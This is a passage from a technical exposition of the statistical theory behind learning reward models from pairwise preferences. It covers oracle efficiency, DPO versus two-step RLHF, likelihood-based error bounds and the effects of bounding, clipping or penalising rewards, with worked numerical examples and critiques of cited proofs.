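The difficulty comes from requiring an answer for every dataset. Suppose instead that many annotators judge each pair and that their choices follow one of these reward functions. Responses with different signs then beat the refusal 73% of the time, and responses with equal signs 27%. We can therefore tell from majority votes which topics have the same sign as the first one, and the problem becomes easy.

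### Oracle-efficient algorithms

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, define an algorithm as oracle-efficient if it is computationally efficient and provably correct when it can call a given oracle. They count each call as taking time proportional to the length of its input, regardless of the class. A method that makes one call on the maximum-cut example is therefore oracle-efficient, although nobody knows how to run it quickly. They observe that researchers have mostly used the label to separate reasonable algorithms from those that enumerate every function.

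An optimisation oracle must solve the fitting problem for arbitrary datasets, while a learning oracle needs to succeed only on independent samples generated by some function in the class. Learning can be much easier, as in the majority-vote example. The estimation oracle is an optimisation oracle, so relying on it requires a stronger assumption than most statistical theorems need. Those theorems already assume that the choices come from a reward function in the class, so an oracle that worked only on such data might be enough.

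Proper learning requires the answer to belong to the class, while improper learning allows any accurate predictor. Rohatgi and Foster note that proper learning is NP-hard for many classes, while researchers think improper learning is unlikely to be. The estimation oracle is proper. It could be relaxed to return a reward function from a larger class, but not just any predictor of choices. A predictor that is not based on rewards may give A a 60% chance against B, B a 60% chance against C and C a 60% chance against A, and no assignment of scores reproduces those probabilities.

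Their main results rank oracles by strength for a reinforcement learning task. An agent sees rich observations, such as images, that depend on a small number of hidden states, and it must find policies that reach all of those states. Under a mild regularity condition, an oracle that predicts an outcome from two observations is necessary and sufficient. If the agent can return to any observation it has already seen, predicting from a single observation is enough. For the more general environments studied in *FLAMBE*, they give cryptographic evidence that the single-observation oracle is too weak even when the agent can return to earlier observations. A Bradley-Terry fit also predicts an outcome from two inputs, but these results concern exploration and don't establish the weakest oracle that suffices for learning from preferences.

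### Methods that need more than one plain call

In its general form, a pessimistic method evaluates each policy by its lowest value under any reward function whose log-likelihood is within some margin of the maximum, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. This requires a minimisation inside a maximisation. An estimation oracle supplies the maximum likelihood, from which the margin is measured, but it cannot search the functions within that margin for the one that gives a policy its lowest value. Optimistic methods, which explore by giving each policy the highest value that the data allow, also need a search under a constraint on the likelihood.

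For linear rewards, Xiong and colleagues replace the inner search with a formula for the uncertainty of the fitted reward. They give two versions. The first subtracts a penalty from the reward of each response, so it needs only one call to each of the two oracles. The second computes one penalty from the policy's average features. Its guarantee is sharper, but the policy improvement oracle cannot handle this penalty because it does not split into a separate amount for each response.

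Their online method collects new comparisons in rounds and refits the reward to all the data in each round. It chooses one policy to maximise the fitted reward with the usual KL penalty. Unless the initial data cover the relevant responses well, it also chooses a second policy to produce responses whose difference in reward from the first policy's responses is most uncertain, within a limit on how far the second policy may move from the first. Choosing the second policy requires another constrained maximisation in addition to the oracle call.

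Repeated refitting is also expensive. With 100 rounds of 1,000 comparisons, reading all the data once per round means processing 5.05 million comparisons, although annotators made only 100,000. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) replaces the refit with an update that uses each comparison once. After comparison t, the new weights are those in the permitted set that minimise

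g_t·θ + (1/(2η)) (θ − θ_t)ᵀ H_t (θ − θ_t),

where g_t is the gradient of the loss on that comparison alone, η is a step size, and H_t is a matrix that adds up the curvature from the comparisons so far, plus a small constant on its diagonal. When the minimum lies inside the permitted set, the update is θ_t − η H_t⁻¹ g_t. This resembles a Newton step with curvature from the whole history but a gradient from only the latest comparison. The time per comparison does not grow with the number already seen, so the total grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

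The result is generally not the maximum-likelihood estimate. For example, if A and B have each won once, the maximum-likelihood gap is 0, but the one-pass update with a step size and a diagonal constant of 1 ends at −0.004 if A won first and at 0.004 if B did. The difference is small here, but a theorem about an exact maximiser does not apply to this estimator, and the paper analyses its error separately.

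### Direct preference optimisation as the same maximisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood over policies, also calls the estimation oracle once. Its function class consists of the implied rewards r_π(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), one for each policy π in a class Π. It needs no policy improvement step afterwards, because the best policy for r_π is proportional to π_ref · e^(r_π/β), which is π itself.

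For any reward class R, let Π contain the optimal policy π_r for each r in R. The implied reward of π_r differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, so it has the same likelihood. The two-step route and DPO therefore have the same maximum and lead to the same policies. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer y, β = 0.5 and the reference policy is evenly split, the two-step route fits a reward gap of 0.99 and multiplies the odds of y by e^(0.99/0.5), or 7.3. DPO solves 0.5 × ln(odds) = 0.99 and also gets odds of 7.3.

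DPO also has the existence problem. If y wins every comparison with y', the likelihood keeps rising as the probability of y' falls towards zero, and no policy that gives y' a positive probability attains the maximum. The difficulty of the maximisation again depends on the policy class. For log-linear policies, in which π(y | x) is proportional to e^(θ·ψ(x, y)) for fixed features ψ, the implied reward gap is linear in θ plus a known amount that depends on π_ref. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* points out that the fit is then essentially a logistic regression. Fitting a full language model involves the same difficulties as training any other neural network.

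That paper compares the two-step route with DPO for linear rewards and log-linear policies, assuming an oracle that solves each optimisation exactly on a finite dataset. Its bounds for the two-step route depend on the number of reward features, and those for DPO on the number of policy features. The comparison favours the two-step route when data are scarce, especially if the reward needs far fewer features than the policy. Replacing the oracle with gradient methods does not change this conclusion, because their errors shrink exponentially.

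Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use "exact optimization" in a stronger sense that includes unlimited data. If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, both the two-step route and DPO reach that policy. They also do equally well if both classes are too small but the policies imply exactly the rewards in the reward class. If only the policy class is too small, the two-step route finds the best policy available and DPO may not. If only the reward class is too small, DPO has the advantage. Mismatched classes are realistic. Shi, Zhou and colleagues note that InstructGPT combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

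The two-step route and DPO can produce different policies even when both are optimised exactly. Suppose the reference policy chooses A, B, C and D equally often, the true rewards are 5 for A, −2 for B and C, and 0 for D, and the policy class must give A, B and C equal probability. At β = 1, the two-step route learns all four rewards. The rewards for A, B and C average 0.33, so it raises their joint probability from 75% to 81%. DPO must give the three responses the same implied reward. They beat D 99%, 12% and 12% of the time, or 41% on average, so DPO fits a gap of −0.36 and lowers their joint probability to 68%. The results differ because DPO averages win rates instead of rewards, which limits the effect of A's large advantage over D.

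With limited data, the two routes can differ even when both classes contain the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k matter, and n comparisons. DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while reward learning that exploits the sparsity achieves an error of order √((k log d)/n). Ignoring constants, these are about 1 and 0.1 for d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000. The DPO bound falls faster as n grows, however, and beyond about 1.1 million comparisons the two bounds no longer establish an advantage for the two-step route.

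## From a high likelihood to an accurate reward

A wrong reward function can fit the recorded choices better than the true one by chance, and this is more likely when the class contains more candidates. The standard accuracy guarantee limits how wrong such a candidate can be. Its proof uses the likelihood to bound a distance between probability distributions, then the errors in win probabilities, and finally the errors in reward gaps.

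### From the likelihood to win probabilities

Let the class contain N functions, one of which is the true reward function r*, and let the annotators choose independently with the Bradley-Terry probabilities of r*. For a candidate r, write P_r(o) for the probability it gives to outcome o of comparison i, and P_*(o) for the true probability. The ratio P_r(o)/P_*(o), averaged over outcomes drawn from the truth, is exactly 1 for every candidate, so its average says nothing about how far r is from r*. The average of its square root does:

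E √(P_r(o)/P_*(o)) = Σ_o √(P_r(o) · P_*(o)) = 1 − h_i²,

where h_i² = ½ Σ_o (√P_r(o) − √P_*(o))² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they agree and at most 1.

For example, if the true reward gap is 1 and the candidate's gap is 2, the square root of the likelihood ratio for one comparison averages 0.9815. Over 1,000 independent comparisons, these averages multiply to about 8 billionths, so the candidate's likelihood is almost never as high as the true reward's.

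Markov's inequality makes "almost never" precise: a non-negative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Take k = N/δ, where δ is the failure probability we are willing to accept. For one candidate, except with probability δ/N,

½ [L(r) − L(r*)] ≤ log(N/δ) + Σ_i log(1 − h_i²).

The fit picks its function after seeing the data, so we need this to hold for all N candidates at once. Their failure probabilities add up to at most δ. Since log(1 − h²) ≤ −h², we get, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every r in the class,

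Σ_i h_i² ≤ ½ [L(r*) − L(r)] + log(N/δ).

The bracketed term is the log-likelihood of the true reward minus that of r. It is at most zero for the maximum-likelihood estimate r̂, so the summed squared distance is at most log(N/δ).

Let p_i be the true probability that the first response wins comparison i, and let p̂_i be the fitted probability. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives (p̂_i − p_i)² ≤ 2h_i². The average squared error in the win probabilities is therefore at most 2 · log(N/δ)/n.

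With 10,000 comparisons and log(N/δ) = 20, which allows about 4.9 million candidates at a failure probability of 1%, the average squared error is at most 0.004, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.063. Halving the second bound takes four times as many comparisons. Keeping it the same after squaring the number of candidates takes a much smaller increase, because squaring N only doubles log N.

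*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves such a lemma for finite classes, but the printed proof loses the factor of 2 by omitting the ½ in front of the log-likelihood ratio. It therefore bounds the summed squared error by log(N/δ), which is too strong even for a class of two candidates. Suppose 10,000 annotators judge one pair of equally good responses, and the wrong candidate gives the first response a 52.76% chance of being preferred. That candidate's summed squared error is 7.62, just above log(2/0.001) = 7.60, so with δ = 0.001 the bound implies that maximum likelihood selects it at most 0.1% of the time. In fact, maximum likelihood selects it whenever the first response gets more than about 5,138 votes, which happens about 0.3% of the time. Restoring the factor changes the constants in the paper's results but not the rates.

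The same argument works when someone chooses comparisons based on earlier answers, because we can take each average conditional on everything that came before. If the pairs are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, we can average over the pair as well as the outcome, so the bound of 0.063 also applies to new pairs from that distribution.

### What the proof needs from the oracle

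The proof uses the quality of the fit only once, to show that L(r̂) ≥ L(r*). The estimation oracle guarantees this because r* belongs to the class and the oracle returns the member with the highest likelihood. A local maximum or the result of a training run stopped early would also suffice, provided its likelihood is at least that of r*.

Theorists often assume that the likelihood is maximised exactly. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study which sequences of states and actions to show an expert, such as a clinician comparing courses of treatment, when experimenting on patients is out of the question. They state that their theory assumes "no optimization error". They build on the analysis of Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), who also define their estimate as an exact maximiser in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement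 Learning*. However, one lemma in that earlier paper holds for every function in the class and adds that function's log-likelihood shortfall to the error bound.

Suppose the optimisation gap is g, so that the log-likelihood of r̂ is g per comparison below the maximum. Its shortfall against the truth is then at most ng, and

(1/n) Σ_i (p̂_i − p_i)² ≤ g + 2 · log(N/δ)/n.

A gap of g = 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm) per comparison raises the bound on the average squared error from 0.004 to 0.014, and the root-mean-square bound from 0.063 to 0.118. More data shrinks the second term but not g. With a million comparisons instead of 10,000, the root-mean-square bound would still be 0.100.

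Reaching the true reward's likelihood is a weaker requirement than reaching the maximum, but only slightly weaker in a small class. Markov's inequality, applied to the plain likelihood ratio, whose average is 1, shows that no candidate is likely to exceed the true reward's log-likelihood by more than log(N/δ). In the example, this bound is 20 nats, or 0.002 per comparison, so an optimiser that misses the maximum by 0.01 per comparison probably falls short of the true reward's likelihood too. The bound grows with log N, so it could be substantial for a very rich class.

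Certifying that a fit is as likely as the true reward r* is also hard, because L(r*) depends on the function we are trying to find. Suppose training stops at an average loss of 0.58. If every true reward gap is 1, the true reward also has an average loss of about 0.58, and the fit is about as good as the proof requires. If every true gap is 2, the true reward's average loss is about 0.37, so the fit falls short by 0.21 per comparison and the bound on the error in win probabilities rises to 0.47.

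Repeated labels give a partial check. The truth's expected loss on a pair is at least 2 · log 2 times the probability that two independent annotators disagree about it. The InstructGPT annotators disagreed 27.4% of the time, which would put the truth's average loss at 0.38 or more, up to sampling error. A fit with a loss of 0.45 on such pairs would therefore exceed the truth's loss by at most about 0.07, which limits its error in win probabilities to about 0.27. This guarantee is weak, and it assumes that annotators who judge the same pair err independently.

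Linear rewards allow a much better certificate. Suppose the weights must have length at most B, and let g_θ be the gradient of the log-likelihood at the current weights θ. Because the log-likelihood is concave, its maximum exceeds its current value by at most B‖g_θ‖ − g_θ·θ. A program can compute this bound and stop when it is small enough. Neural reward models have no such formula, because their log-likelihood is not concave in the weights.

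### From win probabilities to reward gaps

The logistic curve is steepest at a gap of 0, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens on both sides. If all gaps lie between −R_max and R_max, its slope is never less than s'(R_max). An error in a reward gap is therefore at most the slope factor,

1/s'(R_max) = 2 + e^{R_max} + e^{−R_max},

times the error in the win probability. The bound on gaps has to cover both the true reward function and the fitted one, because the step compares the slope at some point between their two gaps.

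With R_max = 2 the slope factor is 9.5, so the error of 0.063 in win probability becomes an error of at most 0.60 in the reward gap. An optimisation gap of 0.01 would raise this bound to 1.1. With R_max = 5 the slope factor is 150 and the bound is 9.5. Two gaps that both lie between −5 and 5 can differ by at most 10, so the bound from 10,000 comparisons is barely tighter than the one that holds without any data.

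When the error is squared, the slope factor must be squared too. Zhan and colleagues square it in their bound on the average squared error in reward differences. Pace and colleagues keep it to the first power but place it outside a square root, which is equivalent.

The square comes from the detour through win probabilities, however, and a more direct calculation removes it. The bound (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2h² is nearly exact for close contests but wasteful for lopsided ones, where a small change in probability produces a comparatively large Hellinger distance. Let a be the true gap and b the fitted one, and let f(t) = log cosh(t/2), whose second derivative is s'(t). For Bradley-Terry probabilities,

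−log(1 − h²) = ½ [f(a) + f(b)] − f((a + b)/2) ≥ s'(R_max) · (a − b)²/8.

The equality follows from writing out the square roots, and the inequality holds because the second derivative of f is at least s'(R_max) throughout the permitted range. The first step of the proof already bounded the sum of −log(1 − h_i²), before we replaced it with the sum of h_i². So for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the average squared error in the gaps of the recorded pairs is at most 8 · log(N/δ)/n times a single slope factor.

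For 10,000 comparisons and log(N/δ) = 20, the two routes give these bounds on the root-mean-square error in reward gaps:

| R_max | Slope factor | Through win probabilities | Direct | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 4 |
| 3 | 22 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 5 | 150 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 22,028 | 1,393 | 19 | 20 |

The direct bound is still informative at R_max = 5, though an error of 1.6 is large enough to reverse many preferences. At R_max = 10, neither bound is useful. Whether a method can avoid the remaining power of the slope factor is a separate question.

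Published theorems differ in the power of the slope factor. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so R_max = 1, and their Bradley-Terry result for a fixed dataset requires a number of comparisons proportional to e^(2/β + 1), where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The factor e^(2/β) accounts for how far the policy can move from the reference policy. The remaining factor of e looks like a single slope factor. The direct calculation supports a single power, apart from the constant, but the route through win probabilities does not. Squaring the slope factor raises it from 5.1 to 26 at R_max = 1, and from 150 to about 22,600 at R_max = 5.

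Sun and colleagues run into the same problem with neural networks. To get from probabilities to rewards, they divide by p(1 − p), the slope at an intermediate win probability, and they conclude that annotators should compare responses whose rewards are fairly close. They also recommend comparing responses to different prompts, partly because the reward gaps are then larger and annotators pick the better response more often. The two recommendations can both be right, because a wider gap makes the recorded order more reliable but makes the size of the gap harder to estimate.

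### Infinite classes

A class with continuous weights contains infinitely many functions, so log N is infinite. But many of these functions predict nearly the same win probabilities, so we can group them. An ε-bracket is a pair of functions, a lower and an upper one, that each assign a number to each outcome of each comparison. A reward function belongs to the bracket if its probabilities always lie between the two. For every comparison, the differences between the upper and lower functions on the two outcomes must sum to at most ε. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain the whole class.

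Zhan and colleagues apply the likelihood argument to the finitely many upper functions. No reward function in a bracket can have a higher likelihood than the bracket's upper function. The upper function's values for the two outcomes may add up to as much as 1 + ε, so it is not quite a probability distribution. With ε = 1/n, this excess multiplies the average likelihood ratio over n comparisons by at most (1 + 1/n)^n, which is less than e. The finite-class bound therefore holds with log N(1/n) in place of log N and somewhat larger constants.

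For a linear reward, we can count the brackets. Suppose the d features of a response form a vector of length at most L (here not the log-likelihood), and the weight vector has length at most B. Because the slope of s never exceeds 0.25, it is enough to use a grid over the weights that fixes every reward gap to within ε. Such a grid needs at most (1 + 4LB/ε)^d points. The logarithm of this count is of order d · log(LB/ε), which Zhan and colleagues also reach by a slightly different calculation.

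With 20 features, LB = 1 and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm of the count is about 212, or 10.6 per feature. If we ignore the extra constants and log(1/δ), the bound on the error in win probabilities rises from 0.063 to 0.21. The size of the rewards matters little at this stage because LB appears inside a logarithm. LB has an exponential effect only through the slope factor.

Counting brackets is much less informative for large networks. If a reward model with a billion weights also needed about 10 nats per weight, the complexity term would be around 10 billion, while the data would contain only a few tens of thousands to a few million comparisons. A bound based on counting weights therefore cannot show that the model is accurate, even if it is.

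An error bound can rely on assumptions about the true reward instead of the number of weights. Sun and colleagues assume that the reward is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response. They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, cut off at a fixed level because it can become infinite when a fitted probability approaches zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound for n comparisons shrinks like n to the power −(1 + α)b/((1 + α)b + d), where b describes the smoothness of the true probabilities and α their regularity. With b = 2, α = 1 and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the exponent is about −0.004, so halving the bound would take 2^251 times as many comparisons. The theorem establishes that the error tends to zero if the optimisation gap shrinks fast enough, but it gives no useful estimate for a dataset of realistic size.

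### The bound for linear rewards

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues avoid the bracket count by using the shape of the log-likelihood near the true weights θ*. Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood weights and d_i the feature difference in comparison i. Their Lemma 3.1, written with both sides squared, says that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/n) Σ_i ((θ̂ − θ*)·d_i)² + λ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ C² · [(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

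The first term on the left is again the average squared error in the reward gaps of the recorded pairs. On the right, d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The number γ is a lower limit on the slope of s, so 1/γ² is the squared slope factor.

The parameter λ appears only in the lemma's measure of error and does not affect the fit. If all the compared responses had the same length, for example, no comparison would depend on the weight on length, and the first term would not include any error in that weight. The λ term does include such errors, but it is bounded only through the restriction on the weights, because two vectors of norm at most B are at most 2B apart. With λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), the two terms on the right are equal, so including the λ term increases the error bound by only a factor of √2. If the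 compared pairs vary in every direction that the weights can take, λ can be zero.

The proof again needs only that θ̂ has a log-likelihood at least as high as that of θ*. At θ*, the gradient of the log-likelihood is noise, because each comparison contributes the difference between the outcome and its true probability, which averages zero. In a suitable norm, the squared length of the average gradient is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. The log-likelihood also curves downwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction that the comparisons distinguish. If θ̂ were far from θ*, this curvature would lower the log-likelihood by more than the noise could raise it. The error is therefore at most about the length of the average gradient at θ* divided by γ. Zhu and colleagues remark that an approximate fit adds a term for the amount by which it misses the optimum.

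With 20 features, δ = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons and a slope factor of 9.5, the bound on the root-mean-square error in reward gaps is 0.47 times C. The bracketing argument gives about 2, before including its own constants. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the lemma does not specify C, but the lemma's bound has no factor of log n.

However, the lemma's printed value of γ is wrong. It is γ = 1/(2 + e^{LB} + e^{−LB}), which assumes that no reward gap exceeds LB. A gap can reach 2LB when one response has features of length L along θ* and the other has features of the same length in the opposite direction. The proof in the appendix correctly places the gaps between −2LB and 2LB and uses the corresponding γ, as does the theorem for rankings. The lemma's value would be right if L limited the feature differences instead of the features. Otherwise, with LB = 2.5 and so R_max = 5,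 it gives a slope factor of 14 instead of 150, and understates the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 110.

Pairs split from one ranking are not independent, so the lemma does not apply to them directly. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for such pairs, where n is the number of rankings. They also analyse the fit that maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking. Its error bound is worse, with a factor of K⁴ under the square root for rankings of K responses, but they attribute this to a loose proof. As the number of rankings grows, the whole-ranking fit has a smaller variance than the pairwise fit.

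Their extension to nonlinear rewards is weaker. The bound has an extra term that depends on how the reward curves as its parameters change and stays the same however many comparisons there are. They leave open how to remove it. Part of the difficulty comes from trying to estimate the parameters accurately. Different weights can give a network the same rewards, so no amount of preference data can identify the true weights. The bracketing bound avoids this problem by measuring errors in reward differences.

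### Which rewards the bound covers

All these guarantees concern differences between rewards, because a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt cannot be determined from comparisons. Zhan and colleagues therefore evaluate a policy by its average reward minus that of a fixed reference distribution. The data limit the uncertainty in this difference but not in either average alone.

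The guarantees also bound only the average error over the pairs that annotators compared, or over the distribution those pairs came from. An average squared error of 0.004 in win probability could mean perfect predictions on 99% of the pairs and errors of 0.63 on the other 1%. On those pairs, the fitted model could give the worse response a high probability of winning.

Error bounds add along a chain of comparisons. If the fitted reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are each within 0.4 of the truth, then the fitted gap between A and C is within 0.8, even if nobody compared A with C. If no such chain reaches a response, any accuracy in its fitted reward has to come from the restrictions that the function class places on that reward.

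## Bounding, clipping and penalising rewards

The accuracy bounds for reward gaps need a limit R_max on their size, because the slope factor grows without bound as the gaps grow. Four common ways to limit rewards are easy to confuse. In what follows, z_i = r(x_i, y_i) − r(x_i, y'_i) is the reward gap in comparison i, where y_i is the preferred response, and clip_c(z) is z clipped to the interval [−c, c].

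- Restricting the class means maximising Σ log s(z_i) over only those reward functions whose gaps lie between −R_max and R_max, or over weights θ of length at most B.
- Clipping inside the loss means maximising Σ log s(clip_c(z_i)) over the whole class.
- Penalising means maximising Σ log s(z_i) minus a cost, such as (λ/2)‖θ‖² for large weights.
- Squashing means fitting r as usual, then training the policy on s(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)), where y_ref is a response from the reference policy.

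| Operation | Does a maximiser exist? | Concave for linear rewards? | Where does the gradient vanish? | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Yes, if the permitted set is closed and bounded | Yes | Only at a maximum inside the limit | Gaps near the limit come out too small |
| Clipping in the loss | Yes for linear rewards, but often not a unique one | No | Wherever every gap is beyond the clip | Gaps beyond the clip are arbitrary |
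| Penalising size | Yes | Yes | Only at the maximum | Gaps shrink towards zero |
| Squashing | Same as without it | Same as without it | In policy training, at extreme rewards | None in the fit, but the policy has a different objective |

### Restricting the class

For linear rewards, the restricted problem is no harder than the original, because the average of two permitted weight vectors is also permitted and the log-likelihood is still concave. The maximiser may lie on the edge of the permitted set, where the gradient need not be zero. If A beats B ten times out of ten and R_max = 2, the derivative of the log-likelihood at a gap of 2 is still 10 · s(−2), or 1.19, and only the limit keeps the gap from growing. A program can handle this by moving to the nearest permitted weights after each gradient step.

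Neural networks often need a different approach, because the reward gaps depend on the weights in a complicated way. One option is to pass the network's output f(x, y) through a bounded function, as in r = (R_max/2) · tanh(f). This keeps every gap below R_max, but the gradient shrinks as f moves away from zero. At f = −3 the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so if the network has given a good response a very low score, training raises that score slowly.

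A limit that is too low makes some preferences impossible to represent. With R_max = 5, no response can have a predicted win rate above 99.3%. Suppose a sensible answer beats a string of random characters in 999 of 1,000 comparisons. The maximum-likelihood reward gap is log 999, or 6.9, but the restricted fit returns 5 and predicts about seven losses per thousand instead of one.

The error can also spread to gaps that are within the limit. Suppose A is truly 3 units better than B and B is 3 units better than C, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often. The true gap between A and C is 6, which a class with R_max = 5 cannot represent. With unlimited data, the fit puts A at 2.5, B at 0 and C at −2.5. Both smaller gaps shrink from 3 to 2.5, and the predicted win rate of A over B falls from 95.3% to 92.4%.

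### Why a bound at the true value biases the estimate

A limit can distort the estimate even if it does not exclude the true reward. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2, the limit is also 2, and ten annotators compare them. The unrestricted estimate is 1.39 for eight wins, 2.20 for nine and infinite for ten. The limit reduces the last two to 2. Since no estimate can now exceed 2 and some are lower, the expected estimate is about 1.72. With β = 0.1, a policy trained on a gap of 1.72 instead of 2 has odds of producing the better response over the other that are 16 times too low.

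| Limit on the gap | Estimate from 8 wins | From 9 wins | From 10 wins | Average estimate | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 2 | 2 | 1.72 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3 | 2.08 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4 | 2.36 | 1.18 |
| None | 1.39 | 2.20 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Loosening the limit reverses the bias, because the log-odds curve gets steeper as the win rate approaches 1. Win rates of 78% and 98% are equally far from 88%, but their log-odds are 1.27 and 3.89, which average 2.58 instead of 2, the log-odds of 88%. A limit of about 2.7 balances the two effects for this pair, but choosing it requires knowing the true gap.

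Wang, Shah and Ravi studied this bias for many items in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*. They consider d items, with every pair compared k times. The true scores sum to zero and lie between −B and B. The standard estimator restricts the fitted scores to the same range, while the "stretched" estimator allows them to lie between −A and A, where A is greater than B.

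In one simulation, the true scores of 25 items were evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and each pair was compared five times in each of 5,000 runs. The standard estimator systematically underrated the best items and overrated the worst. Raising the limit on the size of the estimated scores to 2 greatly reduced the largest bias.

The theorems bound the largest bias in any item's score, given d items and k comparisons per pair. This bias is at least of order 1/√(dk) for the standard estimator and at most of order (log d + log k)/(dk) for the stretched one. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.032 and 0.007 for 100 items and ten comparisons per pair. Each item takes part in about dk comparisons, so the random error in its score is also of order 1/√(dk). The standard estimator's bias is therefore comparable to the random error, and remains so as more data is collected.

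The total squared error over all items is of order 1/k for both estimators, and no estimator can achieve a better rate. Without any limit on the rewards, this error is infinite, because there is always some chance that one item wins all its comparisons.

The theorem holds for any fixed A above B, however close, but only once d and k are large enough, and how large depends on A and B. For a single pair compared ten times, the table shows that loosening the limit can more than double the error. With 100 comparisons, a limit of 2 gives an average estimate of 1.89 and a limit of 3 gives 2.04, but the tighter limit still has the smaller root-mean-square error, 0.19 against 0.32. The simulations of Wang, Shah and Ravi are consistent with this. With a true limit of 1, the squared error usually changed little as A rose from 1 to 3. It rose most when half the items had a true score of 1 and the other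 half −1, so that every score was at the limit. The value of A with the least bias was always above 1 and moved closer to 1 as k increased.

### Clipping the gap inside the loss

Clipping changes the likelihood instead of the class. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use it in chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), a variant of DPO. χPO replaces the logarithm of the ratio t = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) in DPO's implied reward with φ(t) = t + log t, which corresponds to adding a second penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, to the usual KL penalty. It chooses the policy that maximises

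Σ_i log s(clip_c(β · φ(t_i) − β · φ(t'_i))), with c = 2R_max,

where t_i and t'_i are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses.

The extra t can make the implied gaps very large. If a policy makes the preferred response three times as likely as the reference policy does and the rejected one half as likely, then at β = 1 the DPO gap is log 6, or 1.8, while the χPO gap is 4.3. A long text might have a reference probability of 10^−50, so its ratio could in principle reach 10^50. With R_max = 2, the clip treats every gap above 4 as 4.

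For linear rewards, a clipped likelihood always has a maximiser, even if the weights are unbounded and the data are separable, because the likelihood stops increasing once the growing gaps pass c. But the maximiser may not be unique. If A beats B ten times out of ten and c = 2, every gap of 2 or more has the same likelihood, so an estimation oracle could return 2 or 2,000. If the class were instead restricted to gaps of at most 2, the oracle would return 2.

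The clip also makes the problem non-concave. With c = 2, one comparison contributes log s(−2) = −2.13 at a gap of −4 and log s(0) = −0.69 at a gap of 0. A concave function would be at least the average of these, −1.41, at the midpoint gap of −2, but the contribution there is still −2.13. The lower end of the clip causes this. Clipping the gap only from above would preserve concavity, but the predicted probabilities of A winning and B winning would no longer always add up to 1.

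As a result, gradient methods can get stuck on data that would otherwise be easy to fit. Suppose A won all ten comparisons, but training starts with A 3 units below B. The gap is beyond the clip, so the gradient is zero and the clipped log-likelihood stays at −21.3, although a gap of 2 would raise it to −1.3. Without clipping, the gradient would be strongest here. The zero gradient can help when the label is wrong, because a careless choice on an easy pair no longer affects the fit. χPO is unlikely to get stuck at the start if training begins from the reference policy, where every ratio is 1 and every gap is 0.

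Huang and colleagues assume that the true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so no true gap exceeds R_max. Their clip at 2R_max therefore never changes the true win probabilities, and the earlier accuracy argument applies to the clipped gaps. But the policy depends on the unclipped gaps. The bound in the guarantee for χPO grows in proportion to V_max · e^(2R_max), where V_max is the largest gap that any policy in the class implies, so the dependence on V_max is linear rather than exponential.

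The space between R_max and 2R_max makes this possible. Suppose R_max = 2 and the clipped gaps have a root-mean-square error of 0.2. If an unclipped gap is above 4 or below −4, the clipped gap is 4 or −4 and differs from the true gap by at least 2. This can happen on at most 0.04/4, or 1%, of pairs. If V_max = 20, the unclipped error on those pairs is at most 22, so the overall root-mean-square error without clipping is at most about 2.2. If V_max = 4, it is at most about 0.63. Without the clip, the slope factor would have to cover gaps up to V_max. It is about 485 million at a gap of 20, compared with 57 at a gap of 4.

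One could also remove from the class every policy that implies a gap above 2R_max, which would bring V_max down to 2R_max. Huang and colleagues prefer clipping because those policies may be difficult to find in practice. They expect the clip to improve performance, but their main experiment compares χPO as a whole with DPO, so it does not show how much the clip contributes.

Clipped gaps also do not follow the multiplication rule of the Bradley-Terry model. If A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and the clip is at 2, all three gaps count as 2, so the clipped model gives A the same 88% chance against C as against B. This causes no harm if the clip is above every true gap, but if the clip is too low, no reward function can produce the clipped model's probabilities under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

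### Penalties on size and on the mean

A penalty makes large rewards costly without forbidding them. The penalised objective for a linear reward is

L(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖², with λ > 0.

The log-likelihood minus the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² has exactly one maximiser for every dataset. The log-likelihood is never positive, and at θ = 0 it equals −n · log 2 and the penalty is zero. Any θ with ‖θ‖² above 2n · log 2/λ therefore gives a lower value than θ = 0, so a maximiser exists in the closed ball of remaining θ. It is unique because the penalty makes the objective strictly concave.
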